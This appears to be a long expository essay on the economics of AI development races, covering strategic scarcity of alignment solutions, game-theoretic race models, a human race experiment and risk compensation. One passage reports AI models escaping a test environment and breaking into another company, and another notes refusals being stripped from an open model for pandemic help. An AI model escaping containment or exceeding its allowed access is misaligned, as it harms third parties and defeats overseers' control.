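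Knowledge of a software flaw is worth more to an attacker when other attackers lack it, but a defender does not benefit from other defenders' ignorance. A hospital that can protect its computers loses nothing when other hospitals do the same, and may gain because attackers have fewer machines from which to reach it. But it does not want attackers to learn of the flaw before it has installed the fix, which is why a software company often tells its customers about a flaw only when it has a patch ready.

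An aviation safety fix usually belongs at the other end of the scale. Suppose an airline finds that a certain sensor freezes and works out how to prevent it. Few passengers choose a flight by its sensors, so keeping the fix secret wins almost no customers. But a crash at another airline may frighten passengers away from flying. *T* is then smaller than *r*, and the airline is better off if its competitors use the fix. An airline that could advertise itself as the only safe one would have more reason to keep the fix secret. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published a proposal for AI developers to behave more like the first airline, sharing incidents, near misses and alignment methods while they compete on other things.

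Suppose two developers could each build a powerful AI system, but neither dares to run it for fear of an accident. One discovers a method that makes its system safe to run. It might earn 300 while only it has the method, but if its rival gets the method too, each might earn 80. The method is strategically scarce because the rival is afraid to enter the market without it. If the rival were willing to run its system anyway, the discoverer would have to share the market even if it kept the method secret.

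### Would a solution to AI alignment be strategically scarce?

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intended. To argue that an alignment solution would be strategically scarce, one must assume that it would let its holder safely use a stronger system than anyone could without it, and that this system would win a prize that is large and hard to divide. To show that the holder could profit from the scarcity, one must also assume that the solution takes time to copy and that the holder can hide having it.

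The premise about stronger systems has some support, because alignment makes a system more useful as well as less dangerous. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, give the example of a company chatbot that becomes more useful as it gets better at doing what the company wants. They conclude that developers already have strong commercial reasons to do such work, and that public funders should favour alignment research that mainly reduces risk. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* argues that alignment techniques can improve a system's abilities and so give a developer a competitive edge. That edge would disappear once rivals had the same techniques.

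The main objection is that fear may not be holding developers back. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complains that AI companies have no obligation to listen to government testers and make the final release decisions themselves. If companies would run stronger systems even without a solution, finding one would do less to expand what they run. A solution might also make a system worse at its job. Bostrom's paper on openness considers a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer that adopted such a method alone would fall behind, so it would want its rivals to adopt it too.

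The case for an indivisible prize often rests on the idea that whoever is ahead could stop everyone else from catching up. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this for AI agents that seek power on their own account. The leading agent prepares an attack while the one behind it prepares a defence, and the leader wins outright if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20, a lead of more than 10 days lets the leader attack before its rival can defend itself. In one illustration, someone who expects a lead of months, and attacks and defences that take days, would put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. The model assumes that the leader always attacks and that the two sides cannot bargain. It shows how short a lead might be enough for outright victory, but it gives no reason to think the prize could not be divided.

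Whether the prize can be divided matters more than its size. Bostrom points out that if the resources at stake are vast, getting some share of them may matter far more to a person than getting a large share. If utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, as in the corn example, a holder with wealth of 1 gains 13.8 in utility from winning a prize of 1,000,000 and 13.1 from winning half of it. A holder who could split the prize would therefore lose very little by sharing the solution. If sharing leads to a contest for the whole prize with even odds, the holder's expected gain is only 6.9. A person who mainly wants to be rich should therefore be fairly willing to share if a split is possible. A government that wants to be the world's leading power may not be, because only one government can hold that position.

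The premise that copying takes time is easier to defend, since even a published idea usually stays exclusive to its originator for a while. Leaks would shorten that period. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom suggests that military secrets may leak faster as a country's lead grows, so that it can never keep more than about one generation of weapons to itself. A thief might also steal a complete trained AI model, including its aligned behaviour, without understanding the method behind it. Transformer cites a leak at the AI developer Anthropic as a sign that the company's security was not good enough to protect dangerous capabilities. *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions the Trump administration's complaint that China was reverse engineering American models.

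*Peter Jordan's Quick takes* argues that in the extreme case, where anyone can steal any model, being first to train one would bring no commercial or military advantage. Real leaks are slower. A lead of a few weeks might still be enough if the prize can be won in that time, as in the model of attack and defence, but it would be worth much less in a market where customers take years to switch.

Some solutions may be hard to copy because they work on only one system. Bostrom raises the possibility that controlling an advanced AI will depend on details of its design. Whoever held such a solution would have a longer lead, but the case for secrecy would be weaker, since a rival with a different design would gain little from reading about the solution.

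The Enigma secret supports the premise that people can hide the fact that they have valuable knowledge. The British government did not admit until 1974 that it had read the messages. Ratcliff reports that as late as 1970, the former head of the German navy's codebreaking service was sure that the Allies could not have read them regularly, partly because he thought they would surely have mentioned it. But codebreakers, unlike companies, don't have to show customers what they can do. A company that starts selling a much stronger system shows its rivals that somebody has found a way to control one, and Bostrom observes that demonstrating that something is possible can itself encourage others to replicate it.

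Secrecy also deprives a developer of the reputational rewards of publishing, which help it to hire. Bostrom thinks these rewards matter most to the ablest young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their skill. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* recommends that developers publish alignment methods while keeping what makes their systems powerful secret. In the two-developer example, the recruits and goodwill gained from publishing would have to be worth more than 45 to outweigh the lost lead. That seems plausible for a modest improvement in technique, but much less plausible for a solution that could decide who leads the industry. A developer could also publish after its lead had run out and still get some of the credit.

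The most damaging objection to the whole argument is that rivals' accidents can harm the holder. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, an incident the Council on Foreign Relations also discusses. Suppose a rival without the solution has a 10% chance of an accident that would cause the holder a loss of 1,000, and the solution would prevent it. Then *r* rises from 5 to 100, *v(1)* stays at 60 and *v(2)* is 110, so the holder should give the solution away.

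This objection depends on the rival running its system without the solution, whereas the argument for scarcity depends on the rival not daring to. A rival that holds back poses little danger and leaves the holder a large lead, while one that goes ahead poses a great danger and leaves little or no lead to protect. Whether the holder does better by sharing therefore depends largely on how likely it thinks the rival is to go ahead. The likelihood needed to justify sharing depends on the gain and the damage at stake.

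Distrust can keep a solution secret even when sharing it would prevent accidents. Guest and colleagues describe a "bad principal problem", in which better alignment does harm because the person the system obeys wants to misuse it. If a government sees its rival as an enemy, it may prefer that the rival risk losing control of a powerful system rather than control it perfectly.

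## How the prize for being first drives racing

A developer that expects its rivals to take chances has a reason to take more chances itself. Loury's model of a patent race does not include this effect, because a firm that hurries can waste money but cannot hurt anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) added the risk of harm, and later models of AI races build on it.

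### Trading caution for speed

In this model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *x* and chooses a level of caution *s* between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and a losing team gets 1 − *E*, where *E* measures the enmity between the teams, so the prize for being first is *E*. Teams that would be almost as happy to see a rival succeed as to succeed themselves have little reason to race.

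Suppose two teams both know that one is ahead by a gap *d*. The team behind can win only if it is less cautious than the leader by more than *d*. If *E* is 1, losing is worth nothing to that team, so it will give up all its caution if it has to, and the leader can keep a caution level of only *d* without risking its lead. The chance of disaster is then 50% with a lead of 0.5 and 90% with a lead of 0.1. If *E* is 0.5, the leader can be twice as cautious, because the other team would rather lose to a fairly careful rival than win with a reckless AI.

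Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more teams and more enmity can each make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also find, to their surprise, that the danger can grow as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A small example shows how this can happen, with *E* equal to 1 and two teams whose capabilities are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2.

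| What the teams know | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

Teams that know neither team's capability gain too little from cutting corners, so they stay fully cautious. A team that knows only its own capability does best with caution equal to half that capability, so weaker teams take more risk. When both capabilities are public, a team with a lead of more than 1 can be fully cautious, but two nearly level teams give up almost all their caution. Here, the added risk from close races outweighs the added safety from large leads. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, though, the risk is 67% whether teams know one capability or both, so which case is riskier depends on the numbers even in this simple version.

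### Whether it helps to know where rivals stand

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the better performance always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck play a part. If two states have performances *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

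The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.5 gives a state a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1, and more than 99% when *m* is 10. The earlier model is the limiting case where *m* is infinite.

Publishing capabilities makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but makes them cut corners to get ahead if they turn out to be close. When luck matters a good deal, cutting corners only slightly improves a close competitor's chance of winning, so the first effect is larger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead nearly settles the race.

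The American atomic bomb project pressed ahead partly because nobody in Washington knew how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail, so better information about the rival would have made at least one participant less inclined to race.

On their account, a race is likely to be decisive when the technology is the next version of something that already exists, and less decisive when researchers must search among many ideas for one that works. A contest to scale up known AI methods would therefore be closer to the dangerous case than a search for a new approach. They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's carelessness matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side leaves some of the caution to the other.

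### Gan's model of three laboratories

These models show the direction of the prize's effect, but not its size in any particular industry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate that size for frontier AI. In the model, three laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses, once and for all, what share *x* of its computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest.

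More capability research brings the finishing date *T* forward. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so a slow laboratory does its later work with more hardware, which offsets part of the delay from cutting research. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the finish only from 18 months to 22.

Moving slowly gives safety research more time, so each new level of capability is less dangerous when it arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would increase the risk. In Gan's baseline, the knowledge gained reduces risk by more than the longer exposure adds.

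The danger enters as a cumulative hazard *H*, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, and the chance of surviving is e^(−*H*). Each laboratory's own research adds *H*/*N* to the industry's total, where *N* is the number of laboratories. A laboratory's payoff is then

*U* = e^(−average *H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*Πp* + *B*).

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
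| average *H* | Cumulative hazard, averaged over all the laboratories | 1.39 when they race |
| *r* | Discount rate, the cost of being paid a month later | 0.25% a month |
| *T* | Months until this laboratory finishes | 18 when they race |
| *Π* | Commercial prize, which one laboratory wins | 3 times *B* |
| *p* | This laboratory's chance of winning it | One third when they are level |
| *B* | What a laboratory is worth even if it loses the contest | Sets the scale |

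Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by e^*κ*, where *κ* is the contest's sensitivity to speed. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If *κ* were zero, the prize would be awarded by lottery, regardless of speed.

A surviving laboratory gets *Π* + *B* if it wins and *B* if a rival does, so *Π* is its prize for being first. Some laboratory always wins *Π*, so when one laboratory improves its chances of winning, its benefit is purely a transfer gain and the laboratories as a group gain nothing.

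### The hurdle for waiting another month

Gan defines the value of a month, or *V*, as the hazard that one more month of delay removes. If *V* is 1%, a month's delay by all the laboratories lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01.

Consider one laboratory out of three that could finish a month later. Its delay lowers the industry's hazard by a third of *V*. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected value in discounting. It also costs about 1.7 percentage points of its chance of winning. Since the prize is worth 3*B* and the laboratory's expected value is 2*B*, that lost chance is worth another 2.5%. It will therefore wait only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that *V* must be at least 8.25%. In general, a racing laboratory waits only if

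*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *π* is the prize's share of what all the laboratories are worth together, *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*). In the baseline *π* is one half.

The laboratories would judge the same delay differently if they acted as a group. It protects all three of them from catastrophe, and the chance of winning that one gives up goes to the other two. The only cost to the group is discounting, so the delay is worthwhile whenever *V* is at least *r*, or 0.25%. A racing laboratory's hurdle is 33 times as high, and it has three parts:

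| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | *r* | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality (harm to the other laboratories) | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Contest (chance of winning taken from rivals) | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 7.5 |

Over the relevant range, *V* rises with the research share, so a higher hurdle means a faster race. Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory to maximise their joint payoff. Gan also compares it with races that lack one of the two extra parts. The figure of 37 months below comes from Gan's formula for the finishing date.

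| | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing only the contest lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

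The order matters because the two parts multiply. A laboratory that ignores the harm to its two rivals counts only a third of the hazard it should, which triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the chance of winning the prize. If it counted the full hazard, the contest would add 2.5% to the hurdle instead of 7.5%. The share of the risk due to competition for the prize therefore has no single value in this model, and quoting only the 91% would overstate the contest's role.

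The contest's share of the gap also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first, 20% when removed second and 44% on average. The hazard externality then accounts for more of the gap on average than the contest does.

The figure of 7.5% needs even more caution, because Gan did not measure *κ* in any market. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, calculated that *V* would then be 8.25%, and chose *κ* to account for the part that discounting and the hazard externality did not explain. The contest therefore dominates the hurdle largely because Gan assumed a fast race. If laboratories hurry for some other reason, such as overconfidence about safety, this method would attribute that effect to the contest.

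Research spending and risk depend heavily on *κ*, the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates. If the contest is half as sensitive, laboratories spend 8% on research and the risk is 49%. If it is twice as sensitive, they spend the maximum of 95% and the risk is 81%.

Most of the other inputs are assumptions too. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also takes from it a 40% target for the risk under a regime of safety checks, and uses that target to set how quickly safety research makes systems less dangerous. The discount rate and the size of the prize are Gan's choices. The resulting 69 months follow from one scenario and are not a forecast.

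For some inputs the calibration fails. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes laboratories settle on a 50% research share. Each month is then so dangerous that getting through the period quickly itself improves safety, and *V* falls as research rises. The calibration also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the hazard externality then push laboratories beyond a 50% share even without the contest. It fails too if the 40% target rises above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from using powerful systems rather than from training new ones.

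The laboratories can still race despite these failures. When Gan holds *κ* at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff period to 9 or 12 months, they race at the maximum.

The common rule is best for the laboratories, but not necessarily for everyone. The payoff counts only the laboratories' own losses in a catastrophe. It leaves out the harm to other people, which would favour going slower still, and the benefits people would get from having advanced AI sooner, which would favour going faster. A research share of 0.06% is also close to a complete halt. If the rule may delay the finish by no more than a year, the best possible result is a finish at 30 months with a 47% risk of catastrophe.

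One laboratory can achieve little alone. If it adopts the 0.06% share, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the risk to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule brings. Gan also concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it lets each company choose its speed, but that publishing all capability findings immediately would slow the race to the coordinated pace.

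### When rivals can respond to each other

Gan's laboratories choose their research shares once, so none of them can slow down on condition that the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, the two firms share a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

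Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a proportional rate *α*, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. Let *λ* be the disaster rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they cannot keep to the safe pace.
- If *λ* is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or pace.
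- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last, and racing regardless of the danger no longer pays.

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses less by slowing down if its rival slows down too. When both slow down, each loses some of its own growth but escapes some damage from the other, so its net loss depends on *α* − *β*. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses *α* and escapes none of that damage. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the firms race when *λ* is below 0.5 and may either race or slow down when it is between 0.5 and 1.

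In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. That range has width (1 − *g*)*β*, so it exists only because each firm's progress takes profit from its rival. These transfers have a different effect here than in Gan's model. They can trap firms in a race that neither wants, but they do not make the race inevitable.

Firms can keep to the safe pace if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks away, but this works only if they can notice when that happens. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider systems that stay hidden inside a firm for a time *L* before release. A firm that secretly races during that time builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps even if its rival then races too. In the middle range, firms can keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough. With a constant disaster rate above the threshold, a discount rate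 of 3 and the numbers above, the longest delay that still allows this is about seven times as long when *λ* is 0.9 as when it is 0.6, because firms with more to fear from a race are less tempted to start one.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals can be dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how recklessly to compete. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use it to check that the other is keeping its side of an understanding. If AI companies already have an understanding, the repeated case is more realistic, because they watch one another for years. Without one, a company that learns it has lost its lead may still respond as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts.

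Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, whereas in Gan's more productive safety research leads laboratories to race faster.

### Racing for something worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share a fixed total of industry resources, they put more of that total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe, a harm beyond the wasted research money that too many entrants caused in Loury's race.

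Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative even for the firm that achieves it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Suppose a firm expects to lose 10 if it builds AGI itself and 30 if a rival does. The discovery has negative value to the firm, but its prize for being first is −10 − (−30) = 20, so it will spend up to 20 to win. On this account, an executive who warns that AI may be disastrous while investing billions in it could be sincere. The firm might also welcome a rule that slowed everyone down.

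Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few competitors, firms may use extra resources to become safer as well as faster, so restricting computing power could increase that risk.

Risk also rises with the number of competitors in Gan's model, though Gan gives each added laboratory its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed amount. Two laboratories spend 11% on research and face a 53% risk, while four spend 95% and face 81%. The two models differ more on how rivals respond to one careful firm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is large compared with what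 a losing laboratory keeps. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals don't change their speed. A company that slows down therefore can't assume that its rivals will do the same.

### People playing a race game

All of these models assume that decision-makers respond to the incentives they face. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play an online race for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After dropouts and exclusions, the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

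Each player represented a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. In each round, two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

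Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, and only this maximum varied between the groups.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 |
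| 90% | 56% | 7 |

Two players who always chose Safe could expect to earn 59 units each over a race of average length. At the two higher risks, a pair that always chose Unsafe therefore gave up most of what it could have earned. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They had expected the 90% group to be more careful than the 60% group, but the difference was negligible (Cohen's *d* of −0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). Choices in a separate gambling task did not predict who would play Unsafe either. The 10% group, which they added later, played Unsafe more often than the other two, with effect sizes of 0.34 against the 60% group and 0.32 against the 90% group.

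The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after their opponent had chosen it, which would turn an even chance into 70%. Some of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs. In the regression that allows for such differences, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplies the odds by only about 1.3 for a player who has just chosen Safe, compared with 1.8 in the fullest version of the main analysis. The smaller effect could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

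The experiment supports the claim in the title, that falling behind makes people reckless, less well than it supports the idea that people copy a reckless rival. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant in one version of the analysis. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, being further ahead raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

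The experiment also cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player had a rival and the same prize. A version with a smaller prize or no opponent would test that directly. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game lacks the shared hazard that is central to the other models in this section.

Firms differ from these players in ways that could make them more or less likely to match a rival's shortcuts. A company has lawyers, insurers and a reputation to lose, and it can study a decision for months, whereas a player had two minutes and £2 at stake. But managers may also stand to win far more, and nobody tells them the exact probability of a setback. A game like this can show that people are capable of responding this way, which makes it more believable that managers would too. It cannot be used to estimate how often they would, or the value of Gan's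 *κ*. For that, researchers would need to observe how actual companies change their testing and release dates when a competitor moves first.

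## When safer methods lead to riskier development

Suppose someone finds a way to make a dangerous technology safer and publishes it, so that every competitor in a race can use it. The worked example with two developers assumed that both would keep building the same systems, but they might instead use the method to build more dangerous ones.

Risk compensation is taking more risk because an activity has become safer, which cancels part or all of the safety gain. If a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying at any given speed, but he then drives more dangerously and raises that chance by a fifth, his risk falls to 60% of what it was instead of 50%. He would have to drive twice as dangerously to lose the whole benefit. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, compensation usually reduces the benefits of devices such as seat belts and bicycle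 helmets without eliminating them, but competition can make it much stronger.

Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, where people take more risk because somebody else will bear the harm. Risk compensation can also bring some benefit, as when a driver who speeds up gets home sooner. But competitors in a race may gain nothing for themselves, because none gets ahead when all of them speed up.

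### Spending a breakthrough on performance

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built the safety-performance tradeoff model to study this problem, and Modeling Cooperation turned it into a web application. In the model, each company has a frontier, the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough moves the frontier outward, so a company can become safer at the same performance, perform better at the same risk, or choose something in between.

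A simpler game shows how competition can use up the entire gain. Two firms each choose a performance level *p*. A firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. If the winner's system has performance *p*, it causes a disaster with probability *cp*, where *c* is the danger of each unit of performance. A winner whose system works gets 1, and everyone else gets 0. The first firm's expected payoff is therefore

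*p*₁(1 − *cp*₁) / (*p*₁ + *p*₂).

When each firm responds as well as it can to the other, both choose a performance *p* of 1/(3*c*), and the chance of disaster is one third. If *c* starts at one third, both firms choose a performance of 1. A published breakthrough then halves *c*, and each firm can stay at 1 or move to 2. Each firm's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival stays at 1 | Rival moves to 2 |
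|---|---|---|
| Firm stays at 1 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Firm moves to 2 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Each firm earns more by raising performance from 1 to 2, whatever its rival does. If both stayed at 1, the chance of disaster would fall to 17%. Because both move to 2, it returns to 33%. Each firm's expected payoff is then 0.33, the same as before the breakthrough, so the method is worth nothing to the firms. The public is no safer, but customers get systems that perform twice as well, which may be a large social benefit.

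### When performance can rise no further

Compensation stops once companies reach a level of performance that they cannot exceed, or can exceed only at a prohibitive cost. Modeling Cooperation calls this the performance boundary. If the boundary in the game is 3, successive improvements have these effects:

| Danger of each unit of performance, compared with the start | Performance chosen | Chance of disaster |
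|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 33% |
| One half | 2 | 33% |
| One third | 3 | 33% |
| One sixth | 3 | 17% |
| One twelfth | 3 | 8% |

Firms use the first two thirds of the reduction in danger to increase performance, so nobody becomes safer. After that, they cannot use the gains this way, and every further improvement reduces the risk in full. This is the main reason to expect large improvements to reduce risk even if small ones don't.

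A small improvement does the most good among companies that care least about safety. A firm that ignored the danger would already be building at the boundary, so halving the danger would halve its risk. In the game, its risk would fall from 100% to 50%, which is still higher than the careful firms' 33%.

The boundary may also move, because safer methods could encourage researchers to develop stronger systems. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that its model leaves this out. It expects that in that case companies would offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk, though probably less of it than when they are far from the boundary.

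Methods that work only on weaker systems can reduce risk more than methods that work on all systems. Suppose the breakthrough halves the danger only for systems with a performance of 1 or less. A firm that goes beyond 1 faces the old danger and has an expected payoff of at most 0.33, compared with 0.42 if it stays within that limit. Both firms therefore stay within it, and the chance of disaster falls to 17%.

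### When total risk rises

In some versions of the safety-performance tradeoff model, a safety improvement raises total risk. Modeling Cooperation says that this requires two restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice. The improvement must work at every level of performance, and a particular formula must determine who wins the competition.

The formula for the chance of winning matters. So far it has used the ratio between the two performances, so an extra unit counts for less as both systems get stronger. The race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues uses the difference, so an extra unit counts just as much when both systems are strong. With that formula and a decisiveness of 1, firms in the game settle where the chance of disaster is 1 − 2*c*. A breakthrough that cuts *c* from 0.4 to 0.2 then raises performance from 0.5 to 3 and the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%. Each firm's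 expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so both would be better off if nobody had discovered the method.

The assumption that the method works at every level of AI power is probably less realistic than the formula, which other researchers also use. A technique that controls today's AI systems may fail on systems six times as powerful.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a similar result by another route. They model two states that compete to deploy a technology. Each can wait until it has mastered the technology, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. In one example, a disaster costs each state 1, losing the race costs 0.3, and the well-understood version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state tries to use it. Working through the example, with one state a step ahead and both following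 the safest strategies that neither would want to abandon, gives these results:

| Risk of the most powerful version, per attempt | When states deploy it before mastering the technology | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Never | 4% |
| 18% | Only when they are level | 9% |
| 16% | Always | 17% |
| 8% | Always | 9% |

Lowering the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% makes the race more than four times as dangerous, because states that would have held back now deploy it. Even at 8%, the race is more than twice as dangerous as it was at 22%. Safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, since hostile states would deploy their most powerful versions anyway.

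### How much of the gain survives

These examples show that compensation can cancel a safety gain or even exceed it, but their numbers don't describe any industry. Gan estimates the size of the effect using the previous section's model of three racing laboratories, which takes its numbers from an assumed scenario. Gan raises the yield of safety research, meaning the protective knowledge produced per month of research, and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

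| Yield compared with the baseline | Risk if laboratories keep their speed | Computing power they choose to spend on capability research | Risk when they race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

When the yield is a quarter higher, the risk would fall by 12 percentage points if laboratories kept their speed, but it falls by only 9 because they speed up. Across the three higher yields, faster racing offsets between 26% and 34% of the potential reduction in risk. In the last row, the laboratories have reached the most they can spend on capability research, which limits how much of the reduction they can offset.

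When methods are safer, laboratories speed up because a further month of delay would remove less danger. Less productive safety research can also make them speed up, but for a different reason. At three quarters of the baseline yield, a month of delay never removes enough danger to be worthwhile for a racing laboratory. Laboratories then race at the maximum, and the risk is 89%.

The share that survives depends on Gan's assumptions about how safety research works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Developers may also be less calculating than in the models. According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, the loss of usefulness is an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but it might not be the main one.

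The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some idea of how people respond to a change in risk. After the first round, players whose maximum risk of a setback was 60% chose Unsafe 56% of the time, so their actual risk was about 34%. If players with a maximum of 10% had behaved the same way, their risk would have been 5.6%. They chose Unsafe more often, which raised it to 6.4%. By this rough calculation, riskier choices offset only about 3% of the reduction in risk that the lower maximum would otherwise have brought.

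The players compensated far less than Gan's laboratories did, but they had little time to adapt, and none of them saw the game become safer. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which strategies that earn more tend to spread. When this tendency was strong, always choosing Unsafe did best at low risk, while starting with Safe and then responding to the opponent did best at the highest risk. Companies that copy successful rivals for years might therefore compensate more than people in a short game.

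### Safety that customers will pay for

Safety methods can also speed up a whole field by making its products good enough to sell. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment research has this effect. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work.

Nielsen starts from the claim that a deep understanding of nature can always do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. An ASI would speed up discoveries of both kinds, perhaps including cheap ways to kill enormous numbers of people. On this view, the main danger is the power such systems give their users, which remains even if the systems obey perfectly. Developers can build refusals into a system, but others can remove them. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found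 that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

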